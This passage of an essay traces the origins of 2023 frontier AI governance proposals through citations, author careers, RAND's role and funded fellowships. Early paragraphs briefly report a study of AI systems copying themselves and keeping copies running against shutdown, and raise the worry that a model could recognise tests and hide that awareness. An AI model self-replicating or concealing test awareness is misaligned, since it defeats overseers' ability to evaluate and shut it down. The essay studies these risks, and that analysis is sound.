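A conditional pause also depends on the quality of the test that triggers it. In 2023 the test results were mostly reassuring, because a model that failed at simple tasks was very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe. Stronger models pass the simple tasks, and it is harder to determine whether they could cause real harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but it switched them on because it could no longer rule this out. The policy worked as intended in that case, since Anthropic chose caution and had the safeguards ready, so no pause was necessary. A company whose safeguards were not ready would have had a strong incentive to decide that its model did not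 need them.

Testers can also disagree about what they are measuring. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged the risk minimal in models of their own. Pan and colleagues report following the same evaluation protocol, and they found that more capable systems were better at copying themselves, which makes the companies' results harder to explain. Part of the explanation may be that copying files to another process is much easier than earning money, renting servers and keeping the copies running while people try to shut them down. Whether a model reaches a threshold such as Anthropic's 50% success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

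Situational awareness has also become a practical worry. During tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Testers are at least warned when a model says so, but a model that notices and keeps quiet could make an alignment evaluation worthless, as Shevlane and colleagues had feared.

Testing language models for harmful behaviour is *restated* from 2020 and 2022. Dangerous-capability evaluation is *extended*. Ganguli's team had already asked for tests that search for unexpected abilities, and the 2023 texts added a list of catastrophic ones and tied the results to decisions about training and release. The promise to pause when safeguards lag behind tested capabilities is *new* relative to these five sources, and so is the coordinated version. The verdict on the promise is less certain than most, because METR credited "large numbers of people who have worked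 on similar ideas", and one of them may have written the rule down before 2023. The improvisation view is strongest here, because Anthropic adopted its thresholds within two months of the first public report on the self-replication tests and had to leave the higher levels undefined.

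## How the earlier ideas reached the 2023 documents

Several of the 2023 proposals closely resemble older ones, but people can have the same sensible idea independently. An unusual shared feature is better evidence of borrowing than an obvious one. If half of all independent drafters would have included a feature, finding it in both texts can at most double the odds that the later drafters borrowed it. If only one in 50 would have, the odds can rise up to fiftyfold. Almost anyone who regulates a dangerous product would ask for outside tests, so a shared call for them proves little. Using a Korean War-era law to collect reports on training runs is much more distinctive. Few of the proposals have a feature that unusual, so references, careers and drafting records matter more.

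### What the white paper cites

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues lists 286 references. Going by the year printed in each entry, about 115 date from 2023, eight have no date, and the rest (about 57%) are older. This count slightly overstates the share of new work, because seven of the 2023 entries are updated versions of papers whose preprint numbers date from 2019 to 2022. Two papers appear twice in the list and are counted twice.

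An entry's age alone is weak evidence of preparation, because many of the older entries are technical papers about how models work. Sorting the entries by main subject is more useful, although some fit in more than one row.

| Main subject | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research on governing advanced AI, 2019–2022 | About 10 | Structured access, government monitoring, verifiable claims |
| Research on algorithmic accountability and auditing, 2018–2022 | 11 | Model cards, datasheets, third-party audits |
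| Law and regulation outside AI, any date | Nearly 40 | Aviation, banking, medicines, dangerous germs |
| Everything else | About 225 | Technical papers, news, product pages, official documents, policy papers from 2023 |

Each of the ten or so governance papers has at least one author who co-wrote the white paper or gave feedback on it, but no accountability paper has a lead author who did either. Anderljung's group could therefore learn the governance ideas directly from the people who developed them, but probably knew the accountability work mainly from reading it.

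Some of the citations make little use of the earlier papers. Four of the governance papers appear in one footnote as further reading on how to release models. The white paper cites Shevlane and Dafoe's model of who gains from publication only for the general point that AI capabilities can be both useful and harmful.

The omissions are also hard to interpret. The list leaves out Hwang's 2018 paper on computing power, Heim's 2021 posts and the 2018 report on malicious use. Yet the white paper thanks both Hwang and Heim for feedback and cites Heim's work on the cost of training. Brundage and Avin, who led the 2018 report, also co-wrote the white paper, so they knew about the report.

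On licensing, however, the white paper does not cite Scherer or Tutt, the two lawyers who had published detailed approval schemes for AI, or list them in its acknowledgements. Its sources for the idea of licensing AI are two Senate hearings from April and May 2023, Microsoft's May blueprint and two opinion polls. Its detailed precedents come from other industries, and six entries cover the American rules for dangerous germs and toxins alone. As far as the references show, the licensing proposal came from that spring's debate and from existing regulators, and owed little or nothing to the legal scholarship on AI.

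The white paper does not thank Jason Matheny, but it quotes him telling senators on 19 April, "I think we need a licensing regime". For the same hearing, he had submitted the written proposal that companies report large training runs, so at least one of the white paper's authors could easily have read it. But the white paper's source for suggesting that 10^26 operations would exceed any existing training run is a chart of the compute used to train notable AI systems. This supports the simpler explanation that people picked a round number above the compute used to train the largest existing models.

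### A small field

Seven of the white paper's 24 authors had co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in 2020. Three of them, Anderljung, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were among the six people who led the 2023 work. The other four were Avin, Brundage, Hadfield and Hooker. Another six of the 2020 authors, including Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe and Helen Toner, gave feedback on the white paper.

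An overlap of seven authors is only modest evidence that the 2020 report in particular shaped the white paper, because the field was small. It is better evidence that the same few hundred people were available to write both. Rethink Priorities sent its 2022 survey to 229 people who knew about AI governance. If the 2020 report's 59 authors had all been on that list, and the white paper's 24 authors had been picked from it at random, about six people would have worked on both (24 × 59 ÷ 229). Many of the 59 specialized in privacy or hardware and probably were not on the list, which would lower the expected number.

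Many of them changed jobs in between.

| Person | Earlier position | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Jade Leung | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | OpenAI |
| Sara Hooker | Google Brain | Cohere For AI |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Jess Whittlestone | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
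| Jason Matheny | CSET, then the White House | RAND |
| Remco Zwetsloot | OpenAI, then CSET | Horizon Institute for Public Service |

Ideas spread when people change jobs, but citations don't record this. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community's growth by Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, identifies four ways in which its ideas developed and spread: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Online community-building includes career advice, which helps explain how people with similar concerns came to work in so many places. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, concludes in a summary that the community's spread through industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into the worldwide debate on AI.

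The careers in the table fit this account, but "ensures" is too strong if it means that officials took the advice. Because the research deliberately focuses on one community, it cannot show whether AI safety researchers influenced the 2023 texts more than civil-rights lawyers or trade officials, who have their own networks.

### RAND and the executive order

The clearest documented link to a 2023 text is the direct one from ARC Evals to Anthropic's scaling policy, which credits ARC Evals by name. The British links are less direct and consist of consultation replies, interviews with civil servants, and a government adviser who had once interviewed Whittlestone and Clark.

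For Biden's executive order, much of the public evidence comes from a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny in September 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Cruz, Matheny openly acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. Cruz also wrote that the order includes all six recommendations from a senior RAND official's congressional testimony. Alstott (2023) presented those recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* on 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order.

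The match between the testimony and the order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the testimony may have repeated what was in the draft if RAND staff were already working on the order in September. The recommendations also date from 2023, and Cruz does not trace any of them to an older paper. The match helps to show that RAND influenced the order, but not that anyone had prepared the order's contents before ChatGPT.

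Cruz was also making an accusation, and part of it is wrong. He calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is a separate funder. The financial links are real, though. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) notes. Cruz's letter adds that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, and that Matheny sat on the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Cruz does not say which month RAND received the money, so it may have arrived after Matheny's April testimony.

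Matheny's career suggests another source for the reporting rules. In the April testimony, he listed his earlier jobs, which included directing the US intelligence agencies' advanced research programme, serving on a national commission on AI and security, and working at the White House. Someone with that background who wanted the government to know about large training runs could have thought of using a defence statute without help from the AI governance literature. But he had also founded CSET, which produced some of that literature, so his career does not show whether the idea came from there.

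Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked or advised on the order. Dated drafts with those names attached would be far better evidence of that role than six matching recommendations.

### Paid fellows in Washington

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped to announce a plan for AI licences. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profit organisations to pay for such placements.

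The fellowship programme began before the alarm over ChatGPT. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records $2,869,940 for the 2022 group, with an award date of January 2022. Some of the money went to the organisations that hosted the fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit run by Remco Zwetsloot, later took over the programme. Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had co-written one of the older governance works that the white paper cites.

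Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. They then look for a host whose needs match their interests and work there full time for one or two years. Most earned a base salary of $105,000, well below what technology companies pay.

Critics saw a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its own people where they might write the laws that govern it. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their ideology. Zwetsloot said fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors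 who want the fellowships to influence specific policies. He added that former employees of AI companies can be among the companies' harshest critics.

His answer is fairly convincing about individual policies, but less so about the choice of subjects. The 2022 grant was for fellowships in AI or biosecurity, and most of Horizon's fellows in 2023 had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A funder can affect what a congressional office pays attention to by supplying an expert in one subject and not another, even if it never mentions a bill. Applicants are also likely to share some of the funder's concerns. But the fellows' projects included checking AI tools for fairness and running a programme of free COVID tests, which hardly fits the idea of a campaign about future catastrophes.

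None of this shows that a fellow took a particular proposal from an earlier paper and put it in a bill. Blumenthal did not need a fellow to bring him the idea of licences, because he had chaired the May hearing where Altman proposed them. A fellow could still have influenced a bill by turning a general idea into draft text, and emails or marked-up drafts would be evidence of that.

The sums were also small compared with ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro puts the 2022 federal lobbying bill of five big technology companies, Google and Microsoft among them, at just under $69 million. The 2022 fellowship grant was about 4% of that. The comparison is rough, because most of the lobbying was probably not about AI and someone who works inside a senator's office may have more influence than a visiting lobbyist.

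In a footnote on the government's need for expertise, Anderljung and colleagues recommend a programme of this kind, which places technologists with members of Congress, and cite Open Philanthropy's fellowship as a private equivalent. They also thank Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser. Placing experts in government was therefore itself one of the proposals the network had prepared, and its members had started doing it before 2023.

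### Companies, other regulators and auditors

Much of the white paper's section on safety standards draws on existing company practice. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research group. Yonadav Shavit contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. The paper suggests that developers try out safety practices, which could then become standards and eventually law. Its examples include two documents from June 2022, Microsoft's internal AI rules and joint advice from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs on releasing language models. It also cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier use of outside testers.

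OpenAI's apparent influence on the 2023 proposals may partly be the influence of earlier papers on the company, so the two are difficult to separate. Miles Brundage helped write OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release, led the 2020 report while working there, and then co-wrote the white paper.

The companies' interests explain their promises to the White House better than they explain the white paper. The promises did not include independent audits, whereas the white paper recommended audits and discussed making them compulsory, even though people at these companies helped write it. It is less clear whether those interests explain the proposals for licensing, which would burden large developers but could also protect them from competition.

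Officials and lawyers also had their own regulatory models. The white paper has nearly twice as many references to law and regulation outside AI as to the two groups of earlier AI research combined. Two of its authors worked at the law firm Akin Gump. An American lawyer asked in 2023 how to control a dangerous product would probably have mentioned drug approval, aircraft certification and bank supervision. The FDA comparison is so obvious that its appearance in both Tutt's 2017 article and the 2023 debate is almost no evidence of borrowing.

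The algorithmic-accountability researchers contributed more than the list of people involved suggests. Anderljung's group presents its risk assessments as continuing "a long tradition in AI ethics" of publishing facts that bear on a model's risks, citing model cards and datasheets. That is generous, since the idea of testing whether a model can deceive its evaluators or help to make a weapon came from researchers worried about catastrophe. The accountability researchers' influence is much clearer on outside audits, because Raji and others in the field had carried out audits and studied how other industries organise them.

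The best explanation therefore differs between mechanisms. Structured access and staged release very likely carried over directly, because the same people worked on these ideas before and after 2022 and the white paper cites them. For licensing, it is at least as plausible that the idea was modeled independently on familiar regulators. Outside testing has several likely sources, including company practice, the accountability researchers and the 2020 report, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

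### Whether other ideas lost out

Lazzaro reports that some critics feared a well-funded network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. This worried them more than where the ideas came from. The white paper partly answers this criticism by describing frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies and calling on governments to urgently address the risks of current systems.

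Such a statement is easy to make, so what officials heard and did is better evidence. The three witnesses at the Senate hearing of March 2023 were Matheny, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023). All three witnesses at the September hearing came from policy research centres that work on technology and security, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023). That hearing was about national security threats, which accounts for much of the difference.

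Biden's order also had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so frontier AI did not displace those subjects from the year's most important American document on AI. Congress passed no comprehensive law on either frontier AI or those other subjects in 2023. The critics may still be right that frontier AI drew attention away from other problems, since senators who spend time on engineered pandemics have less time for hiring software. Nobody can observe the bills that Congress would have considered otherwise, so this version of the criticism is hard to confirm or refute.

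Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism about quality. It argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. The white paper's references give this some support. Of the ten or so older governance papers, it cites only the one on certification in a journal or conference version, compared with eight of the 11 accountability entries.

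Some of the governance papers also appeared in academic publications, and sharing work quickly is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. But if a proposal circulates mainly among people who share its assumptions, the economists or trade unionists who would object to them may never read it. Involving outsiders early would help more than adding them at the end, because by the end a group has usually settled which problem it is trying to solve.

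### Participants' later accounts

Anderljung and Brundage co-wrote the February 2024 paper on computing power, which credits Hwang's early work. The white paper, published seven months earlier, did not cite that work. The later credit suggests that the white paper left it out by oversight or to save space.

Accounts written later can also omit parts of the history. Heim and Koessler's 2024 list of works proposing compute thresholds left out Matheny's testimony, although Heim knew the subject well and had commented on the white paper. Even an expert participant's account therefore needs checking against dated documents.

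Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser, recalled a technical paper as the signal he stressed, the 2020 study of scaling laws, rather than any policy paper. The white paper, by contrast, cites his own earlier work on cybersecurity and disinformation. An official could conclude from the scaling study that the government should watch large training runs, even without having read Hwang or Heim.

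Sara Hooker later criticized compute thresholds, so the white paper's co-authors can't be assumed to have shared one view. Her name on the 2023 paper shows that she took part in the discussion, but it doesn't show that she helped introduce the threshold.
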